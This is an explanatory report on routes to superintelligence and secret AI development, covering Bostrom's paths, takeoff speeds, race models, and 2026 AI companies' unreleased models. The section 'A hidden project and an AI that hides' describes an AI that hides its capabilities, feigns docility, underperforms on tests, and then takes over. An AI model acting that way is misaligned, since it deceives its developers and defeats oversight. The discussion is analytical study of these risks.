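# Secret Development and Other Routes to Superintelligence

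## What superintelligence means and how its routes differ

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind far more capable than any human's. Most current discussion of it goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review in the journal *Futures* (Brundage, 2015), describes the book's three parts, which cover how such a mind could come about, the reasons to expect a catastrophe by default, and strategies for avoiding one.

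Bostrom calls an intellect superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, opens her summary of its second chapter, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, with this definition. "Greatly" excludes a mind that is only a little better than a good human expert, and "virtually all domains" excludes one that excels only in a narrow field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it cannot run a company or design a vaccine.

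The second condition is stricter than it looks. In the discussion of *SRG 4*, the group's next installment, one participant imagined a person three standard deviations smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann. Such a person could perhaps master any one field, given time, but could not be an expert in all of them at once, because human life is too short and human memory too small.

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined superintelligence by comparison with the best human brains and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) did not define the term precisely, because its argument about when to launch such a system did not depend on the exact threshold. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but the vagueness becomes a problem when somebody has to decide whether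 a particular system is superintelligent.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

A mind can outdo humans in more than one way, and Bostrom's third chapter separates three.

A speed superintelligence does the work of an ordinary human mind, only much faster, according to *Speed superintelligence* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Bostrom's example, which Milan (2024) reproduces at length in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a copied human brain running on a computer at ten thousand times biological speed. It could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed equal 40,000 hours of thinking, or about four and a half years without sleep. At a million times biological speed, an eight-hour working day equals roughly nine centuries of thinking. The writer Kevin Kelly, whose objection Grace reports in *Superintelligence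 6*, thinks that slower processes would soon hold back progress. For example, a drug trial that follows patients for two years would still take two years, however fast the scientist thinks.

The EA Forum defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom mentions the internet as a whole, including its users, as one candidate. This form does best on work that can be divided into parts. Grace writes in *Superintelligence 5* that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact online in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. She suspects that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. She considers one exception, which is that a group may bring more varied knowledge,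 though a single fast mind could also try varied approaches one after another.

EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a quality superintelligence as one that thinks at least as fast as a person and is qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals. More time and more companions would not help a dog learn algebra, and some problems may be beyond people in the same way. Brundage notes a related claim, which Bostrom took from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

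The three forms differ in what Bostrom calls "direct reach", meaning that each is good at different tasks. He thinks their "indirect reach" is the same, because any one of them could eventually build the others. A speed superintelligence that spent a few subjective centuries on AI research might well design a quality superintelligence, so the first form to be built could later be replaced by another.

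### Bostrom's five paths

The book's second chapter lists five ways to reach superintelligence. Artificial intelligence is software that people write or train to think, without copying any particular brain. Whole brain emulation builds a working computer model of one brain from a detailed scan. Biological cognition means making people smarter through nutrition, drugs or genetic selection. Brain-computer interfaces connect a living brain to machines, for instance through implants that would give perfect recall. Networks and organizations link many minds so well that the whole becomes superintelligent even if no member is.

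In the diagrams of *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, only AI and brain emulation lead to full superintelligence. Better biological brains might yield a weak version, brain-computer interfaces probably would not produce superintelligence, and networks matter mainly because they speed up work on AI and emulation. Bostrom favors machines for physical reasons. By the figures in *Superintelligence 5*, digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. Engineers can also copy and edit software, and can add more hardware than would fit in a skull.

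In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom described three branches of the AI path. The "neuromorphic" branch borrows principles from the brain, the mathematical branch works from first principles, and the brute-force branch relies on large amounts of hardware instead of insight. He preferred the mathematical branch because its builders would have to understand what they were making. Today's machine learning owes more to the other two. It uses enormous amounts of computing power to train networks loosely modeled on neurons, and it has advanced a long way without the deep understanding Bostrom hoped for.

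Progress on one path can also advance another. Bostrom expected that attempts at brain emulation would lead to neuromorphic AI before anyone had a good emulation, and that smarter humans would shorten the time until machines surpass them.

### Four questions about any route

People also describe routes to superintelligence as secret, gradual or distributed. "Secret" refers to who knows about the development, "gradual" to how fast superintelligence comes, and "distributed" to how many actors or systems are involved. The paths on Bostrom's list, such as AI and brain emulation, differ in what the superintelligence is made of. Secret, gradual and distributed routes are therefore not additions to his five paths, and a secret project could, for example, build superintelligence using AI.

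Four of Bostrom's five paths to superintelligence concern the material a mind is made of, but the fifth, networks and organizations, concerns the number of minds. Those minds could be people, AI systems or a mixture.

Since the questions are separate, the answers combine. Two invented cases show how.

| Question | A company's hidden AI program | An open brain-emulation program |
|---|---|---|
| What is it made of? | Machine-learning models | A software copy of a scanned brain |
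| How many actors or systems? | One company, running many copies of its models | Laboratories in a dozen countries |
| How fast does it come? | Over six years, each model somewhat better than the last | Decades of preparation, then a jump within months |
| Who knows? | Senior staff and perhaps one government | Anyone who reads the journals |

In the first case, development is secret and gradual. The gap between what the company has and what outsiders believe it has widens without any sudden breakthrough. This secrecy can be more or less complete. Outsiders may not know that a project exists, or they may know all about the company but misjudge how capable its best system is.

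In the second case, development is public but the result arrives abruptly. One participant in Grace's reading group explained that emulation might work this way because it copies a finished technology from nature instead of designing one from scratch. Before the copy works, the research may produce little that looks like intelligence. Bostrom adds that the amount of warning depends on which of the three necessary technologies (scanning, modeling and hardware) matures last. The public could therefore know about the research without knowing when to expect the result.

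The number of AI systems can differ from the number of companies that run them. One company can run thousands of cooperating systems, and a dozen rival companies can each depend on a single system. A rule that binds every company would apply in both cases, but a rule about how AI systems may communicate would matter much more in the first.

### Takeoff, lead and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but Grace did not find his argument convincing.

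Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses "takeoff" differently, to mean the full automation of AI research and development. His median estimate is that this will happen by the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. As Bostrom uses the word, this event would fall near the start of takeoff, so Kokotajlo's date is not a forecast of superintelligence itself. Bostrom also allows in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that there may be no particular moment of launch, only a continuous and distributed series of advances and deployments.

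A project's lead is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival. How much the lead matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. A project with a six-month lead would finish a three-week takeoff before its rival had begun one. In a takeoff that lasted twenty years, the same lead might matter very little.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other forms of power large enough to let its holder dominate the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on everyone else's capabilities, so a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today.

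History offers only rough comparisons, and readers of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) argued over two of them. The first was the Spanish conquest of the Americas, in which Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases and large numbers of local allies were responsible for much of that success. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could recruit human factions too, so the presence of allies does not undermine the comparison. The second was the brief American monopoly on atomic bombs. One reader thought the United States could have used it to dominate the world. Another doubted this, since the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that the United States was a large part of the world to begin with, and that a small group inside it would have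 found domination much harder. Superior technology alone does not settle whether an advantage is decisive, because allies, defenses and the willingness to use force also matter.

### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. The usual unit for a single training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

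For a stock of hardware it is easier to count chips, but chips differ greatly in power. The research group Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the method, which amounts to this:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

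Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s make 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

H100-equivalents are a convenient but crude unit, because they are based on manufacturers' specifications, while real performance also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, in a November 2026 analysis, that capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold. The unit can therefore understate how much more work newer chips can do.

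### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, machine learning at large scale is far ahead of every other path, though no publicly known system yet meets Bostrom's definition. Companies already sell systems that write software and converse in many languages, whereas nobody has emulated a human brain, and neither implants nor genetic selection has produced people beyond the normal human range. The hardware for machine learning is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Of the AI compute that buyers have acquired since 2022, 72 percent is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China.

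## Bostrom's scenario of a secret project

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one project could get so far ahead of all the others that it could dictate the future. He splits this into three questions: whether the front-runner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether it would use that advantage to suppress its competitors and form a "singleton" (a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top), and how large the successful project would be. He also considers whether governments would see superintelligence coming. He never describes a secret project from beginning to end. The scenario that readers take from the chapter combines his answers to these questions, which he gave with very different degrees of confidence.

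Bostrom asserts some of these claims. He calls it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time. He expects governments to try to nationalize any project on their territory that they think is close to takeoff, and he thinks that whoever controlled the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. He only declines to rule out other claims, such as that a lone hacker might succeed, that an ordinary software company might serve as a front, and that intelligence agencies might miss the project entirely. The secrecy in the scenario comes almost entirely from these possibilities.

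In *Superintelligence*, a review article with the same title as Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Goertzel (2015) complains that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often discuss worst cases as if they had shown them to be likely, when their formal arguments show only that they are possible. He also finds in Yudkowsky's writing, and less strongly in Bostrom's, the view that it might be best for a small elite to develop advanced AI in secret, which is a separate question from whether anyone could do so.

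As an argument, the scenario needs four premises:

1. One project's lead is longer than the takeoff.
2. The project stays hidden while its system grows.
3. Rivals and governments do not act in time.
4. The resulting system gives its holder enough power to matter.

### A lead longer than the takeoff

To estimate how long leads usually are, Bostrom collected six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

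| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
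| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

All six leads are longer than a one-week takeoff. Three are longer than a one-year takeoff, two are longer than a four-year takeoff, and none is longer than a ten-year takeoff. Bostrom concludes that a fast takeoff would almost certainly leave one project with no close rival, that a slow one would probably involve several projects at once, and that a moderate one could go either way.

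Bostrom then adds a complication that favors the leader. Suppose that takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. The first nine months are spent reaching what he calls the crossover, after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and the last three are spent getting from there to superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but its rival, which started in month 6, does not reach the crossover until month 15. In a takeoff that speeds up like this, the leader finishes before its rival reaches the crossover if its lead is longer than the final stretch, which here is three months. Five of the six historical leads would be long enough.

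Six cases are not many, and the gaps depend on what counts as the same achievement. The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb ends with a Soviet test in 1955, but it would be less than a year if it ended with the 1953 Soviet test of a bomb with some fusion reactions. All six cases are also heavy engineering projects, and Bostrom thought that mathematical inventions might be closer to AI. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics discovered its two central methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s, a lead of several years that outsiders did not know about.

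The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a project with a tiny share of the world's resources could open such a gap in AI. In a passage that Brundage quotes, he describes intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so that "there's no one place to improve it". A project would have to improve thousands of modules faster than everyone else combined. Hanson compares this to a medieval blacksmith forging "industry" on his own, when industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

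In a guest note for KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant replied that a project would not need to outproduce everyone if it could overpower the world's armies or steal what others made. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others were much more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with large-scale theft.

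In the AI Impacts post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo argues that a leading project can lengthen its lead even without a sudden jump, because it can hoard its own innovations while still reading or buying what everyone else produces. He is answering the usual form of the objection, which holds that growth will be continuous and that trade and theft will spread each advance among many projects.

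Events since 2014 have only partly supported Hanson. Developers train one large network that becomes useful at programming, mathematics and translation together, so they did not have to build thousands of modules by hand. But rival companies have often matched one another's advances within months, as he would expect if ideas leak and spread.

Hanson also expects a longer takeoff of roughly a decade, twice the longest lead in Bostrom's table. He extrapolates this from earlier accelerations in economic growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* grants the trend but asks what justifies extending it to this case. Neither side has much evidence about the length of the takeoff, on which the first premise depends.

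### Staying hidden

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that AI research required only a personal computer, and that people could do some of the theory with pen and paper. He thought a small group might succeed if superintelligence depended on getting a few basic principles right and others had already published most of the groundwork. Such a group could hide behind an ordinary software business, and only experts who read its code closely would discover the project's purpose. Such experts are scarce, so a government could check only a few suspects. But he noted that capable researchers usually leave trails, such as papers, degrees, conference talks and messages to colleagues.

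The idea that a small hidden team could build superintelligence has become less plausible. One of today's largest training runs would take a single H100 chip thousands of years, so developers use enormous clusters of chips that no lone hacker can afford. Bostrom did allow that the first human-level machine might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers. Someone might still discover a far cheaper training method, but that possibility alone is little reason to expect one.

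A large project can still be secretive, however, since a developer can run its data centers openly and conceal only how capable its best unreleased model is. The scenario then requires a well-funded organization that outsiders misjudge, rather than a small, unknown team.

Secrecy of either kind has drawbacks. Hanson points out that a project that shares nothing may stop others from building on its work, but it also earns no revenue from that work and so has less money to grow. Grace similarly argues that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it in the hope of seizing power, even though it might well have looked like a means of rapid self-improvement.

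A project that does make money in secret may attract attention by making too much. A participant in Grace's group imagined a hedge fund whose AI was superhuman at trading, hacking and reading business documents. Other traders would notice the fund's success at once, and an insider-trading investigation would probably follow, long before the AI had learned everything it needed to take over the world.

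A project can also hide its progress without hiding the idea behind it. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb* that teams in many countries knew in advance how much the bomb might matter and tried to build it. The same is true of AI today, so rivals are likely to keep working hard whether or not they know about a particular breakthrough.

In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argues that technologies rarely advance in large lumps, rarely improve abilities across the board, and, if powerful, rarely stay secret within one project for long. A technology that did all three would be rarer still. He puts the probability of the whole scenario at much less than one percent. That figure also covers later steps, including an AI's goals changing radically without its owners noticing, so it is not an estimate for secrecy alone.

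It is therefore hard for a project to stay both hidden and ahead. Bostrom thought that a well-funded international project would have a good chance of finishing first if its rivals had to stay small and secretive to escape detection. A short takeoff would make secrecy less of a handicap, because the project would have to hide its most revealing stage for only a few weeks. If the takeoff lasted many years, the project would have to keep a growing number of people quiet while doing without customers and outside help.

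### Whether anyone would act in time

Bostrom expected powerful states to respond forcefully if they understood what was happening. They would nationalize projects at home and might use espionage, bribery, threats or conquest against projects abroad. A state that could not capture a foreign project might destroy it. Rivals could also form a coalition against the leader, as in the objection in Kokotajlo's post.

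These responses require somebody to notice and believe the evidence. In 2014 Bostrom saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for promising AI projects, and he suggested several reasons why they might continue to miss them. Some breakthroughs are hard to forecast. Officials might avoid a subject they associated with hype or a discredited figure, and industry lobbyists might discourage warnings about a profitable business. Leaders might also ignore good advice. To get the American bomb project started, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who remained skeptical even after the project had reached full scale.

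Bostrom thought that a complete failure was most likely if the breakthrough came before the issue was prominent. The issue is now prominent. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI of at least human level. Governments now know that such projects exist, though they may still misjudge how far a particular one has got.

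Government action might not end the secrecy either. Bostrom distinguishes the people who build a system from those who decide how it is used. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, mostly construction workers and building operators, but the US military controlled it and answered to the government. A state could take over a private AI project and keep it running with more money and stricter security, which would hide it better from other states and the public.

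### Enough power to matter

*The free world must prevail*, part of the series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. A country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but Aschenbrenner thinks this would not be true of superintelligence, which he compares to the arrival of atomic weapons.

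Bostrom supports a similar conclusion by listing six "superpowers" that an AI might use to gain control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic production. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, so being the best hacker in the world would not be enough.

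The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suspects that growing complexity may stall AI research. He notes that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. He thinks computers might end up about as smart as humans, with quicker access to much more knowledge. A project that ran very large numbers of such minds at high speed could still be formidable, so such a limit would weaken the premise without refuting it.

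Grace also objects that AI systems could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties might control different copies. This objection applies more to companies that sell their systems than to a secret project that keeps every copy to itself.

People who gained a decisive advantage might also decline to use it. Bostrom's possible reasons include risk aversion, moral scruples, cost and the fear of being overthrown by one's own side. For example, if sixty people in a group of a hundred seized power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could do the same again. Each member has a reason not to start, because they might be excluded later. Bostrom argues that a single unified AI would not face this problem, so it matters whether the people running a secret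 project would actually control it.

### A hidden project and an AI that hides

People in a secret project hide their work from outsiders, but an AI could also hide its abilities or aims from the people who made it. Bostrom discusses this separately in his sixth chapter, where he describes an AI takeover in four phases. Researchers first build a "seed" AI that can improve itself. The AI then becomes better at AI design than they are, and its intelligence grows rapidly. In the third phase, the "covert preparation phase", it makes long-term plans, hides how capable it has become and perhaps pretends to be docile. Finally, it acts openly once it is strong enough not to need secrecy.

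Either kind of concealment can occur without the other. A public company could publish all its test results and still mislead everyone, in good faith, if its AI deliberately underperformed on the tests. The staff of a secret laboratory could know exactly what their system can do and keep it to themselves.

There are nevertheless good reasons to expect a secret project and an AI that hides its progress to occur together. A secret project has fewer people who might notice the AI's deception, and it cannot easily invite independent testers. Its security rules would also keep a worried employee from consulting outside experts. If the AI hid its progress, the staff would pass false information to any government supervising them, and nobody else could correct it. Bostrom adds that an AI made of perfectly loyal parts could keep secrets better than a human organization, since it would have no disgruntled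 employees for a competitor to recruit.

Hanson objects that owners who constantly test a profitable and powerful system would notice a radical change in its goals. Bostrom answers that good behavior under testing is weak evidence once a system is capable enough to behave well on purpose. But he says a watchful developer might notice when an AI first realizes that it should hide something, because it has not yet hidden that realization. This chance could pass quickly, and in a secret project only the staff would be there to take it.

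### Whether secrecy makes a race more dangerous

Secrecy could let one project get ahead unseen, and it might also change how carefully everyone else behaves. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied this second effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's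 success as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters more than skipping precautions.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, because the team would have won anyway one time in *n* and now runs an extra risk when it does. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

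*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

with a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, the formula becomes *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), and weak teams take the most risk. If every capability is public, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the gap between its capability and that of the second-best team. It can then afford to be careful only when it is well ahead. Working through the paper's formulas for a few cases gives these probabilities of disaster:

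| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter rivals (*e* = 1), skill important (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five bitter rivals, skill important | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two milder rivals (*e* = 0.5), skill important | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two milder rivals, skill unimportant (*μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Between bitter rivals, publishing capabilities never lowers the risk and can raise it, because two teams that learn they are close both cut precautions. In the last row, however, public information is safer than private information, which is an exception to the claim in Bostrom's book that the race gets worse with each increase in information.

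A secret project would presumably know how capable its own system was, so it would not get the full benefit of ignorance. Secrecy moves the teams from the last column to the middle one, which lowers the risk from 42 to 33 percent in the first row and raises it from 67 to 78 percent in the fourth. The model also assumes that everyone knows how many teams there are, so it cannot represent a project whose existence is secret. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can undermine the trust that teams would need for a safety agreement.

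Their result depends on another strong assumption, which is that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed it. In their model two states compete, and the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

e<sup>*mk<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / (e<sup>*mk<sub>i</sub>*</sup> + e<sup>*mk<sub>j</sub>*</sup>)

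Here e is the mathematical constant, *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is ahead by half a point wins about 62 percent of the time when *m* = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time when *m* = 10, which is close to the older model.

Public information now leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to sacrifice safety to win if they learn they are close together. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so publishing capabilities usually makes the race safer than keeping them private. They also describe an earlier model by Stafford and others, in which a larger gap between the competitors raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

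Which result fits AI depends on how predictable progress is. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Building ever larger models looks more like extending an existing technology, which gives some support to the original warning about information. A secret conceptual breakthrough like the one Bostrom imagined looks more like the result of a wide search, and in that case openness about capabilities would probably help.

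These calculations leave out the danger of racing out of fear of a rival that is not really racing. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) recounts how physicists at a secret meeting in Berkeley in 1942 considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The worry persisted until the first test in 1945. The physicists went ahead partly because they feared a German bomb, although Germany had decided in 1942 against a full-scale program. Einstein later regretted his part in starting the American effort and said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. There might have been much less of a race if the two sides had known more about each other.

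In a later paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom distinguishes between kinds of openness. He thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly beneficial. Openness about source code, scientific ideas and possibly capabilities could bring competitors closer together just before advanced AI arrives, and the winner might then be unable to use any safety method that took extra time or reduced performance. A developer could follow this advice by keeping its code secret and publishing its goals and safety measures, but it could not do so while hiding the project's existence.

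## AI companies and the models they keep internal

A developer can hide that its project exists, how capable its systems are, how it made them, and what it uses them for. The small team that Bostrom imagines working behind an ordinary software business would hide all four. The large AI companies of 2026 operate in public, but outsiders usually learn what a new model can do weeks or months after the company's employees do.

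The effect of secrecy depends on what a company hides. A government cannot inspect a project it has never heard of. If it knows about the company but underestimates the model, it may see no reason to inspect. Secrecy about methods mostly stops rivals from copying them, and doesn't necessarily mislead anyone about the danger. Secrecy about uses can be more serious, because a company could use its best model for AI research while appearing only to sell an ordinary chatbot.

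A project counts as secret here if it deliberately hides its existence or its true level of capability. Having trade secrets is not enough, because almost every technology company would then qualify. An unreleased model is not necessarily secret. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic published a system card (a long report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the public could not use.

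| What a developer might hide | OpenAI and Anthropic | Safe Superintelligence Inc. |
|---|---|---|
| That the project exists | No | No |
| How capable its best system is | Partly | Yes |
| How it made the system | Mostly | Yes, except from a few partners |
| What it uses the system for | Partly | Yes |

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Of the publicly known companies, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) comes closest to Bostrom's secret project. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* includes his remarks to Bloomberg that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. Fortune (2024) reported that the founders also promised not to be distracted by product cycles.

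Sutskever has since become less sure of this plan, which the company calls a "straight shot". When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in November 2025 whether he still planned to do it, he answered "Maybe". He liked avoiding the trade-offs that market competition forces on a company. But he said progress might take longer than he hoped, and he had come to think it important for people to see powerful AI at work rather than just read about it. He added that he would release even a superintelligence gradually. In that case the straight shot would mainly determine how capable the first public system was.

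By November 26, 2026, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) had released no model, product, paper or demonstration to the public in 29 months, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026). Rumors of a launch in August and October proved wrong. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, gives a 40 percent chance that SSI will still have released nothing by the end of 2028.

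Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised about $8 billion with a staff of roughly 50, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). When it raised money in 2025, even investors had seen little of its research, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. The chipmaker Nvidia invested in July 2026 after what it called "rare access" to that research (NVIDIA, 2026). The deal is supposed to give SSI about ten times as much compute.

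Outsiders cannot tell from this whether SSI is ahead of everyone or far behind. Patel pointed out that OpenAI, by public estimates, spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had by then raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever replied that his competitors spend much of their money on serving customers and divide their research among many projects. He also noted that no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed more than 64 chips. A new idea can therefore start small, but the transformer became important only after others had tested it at much larger scale. SSI is a secret project in this report's sense because it hides its capabilities, but no public evidence shows that it is close to its goal.

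### How far ahead internal models are

In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before a company announces it.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles public information on when outside testers became involved before a release. miclchen used an AI model to collect the information, then checked some of the entries by hand.

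| Model | Earliest date for outside testers | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (recruitment began) | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | May 13, 2024 | About 2.5 months |
| GPT-5 | July 10, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 24, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | 12 days |

These intervals are minimums, since a company has some version of a model before it gives one to testers. They get shorter, but that may only be because testers got access later. They also don't measure how long the finished model was in use, because testers often receive an earlier version.

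Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It announced the model six weeks later, on April 7, and gave access only to selected partners. The general public got its first model of this class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, fifteen weeks after staff got access to the early version.

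For some skills, the gap is even longer than fifteen weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but with extra safeguards. When the safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity, an older, weaker model answers instead. The safeguards also cover some work on building frontier AI models, such as designing AI chips. The public could therefore use the new model for most purposes, but not for some of the work that would matter most in a race to superintelligence.

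*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of November 24, 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

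The same report states that these models do not yet surpass human intellect in virtually every field. They are therefore not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson disputed that the gap exists.

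Mathematical results are evidence that anyone can examine, unlike the accounts of anonymous employees, who could exaggerate. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. These results set a lower limit on the internal models' ability in mathematics, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the same models could plan a military campaign or run a company.

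This is a change from 2025, when the EA Forum essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* could still assume that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones.

### Why a company might hide an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they quickly surpass people in every important field. Kokotajlo argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025) that a company would probably try to keep such an explosion secret. His argument starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task.

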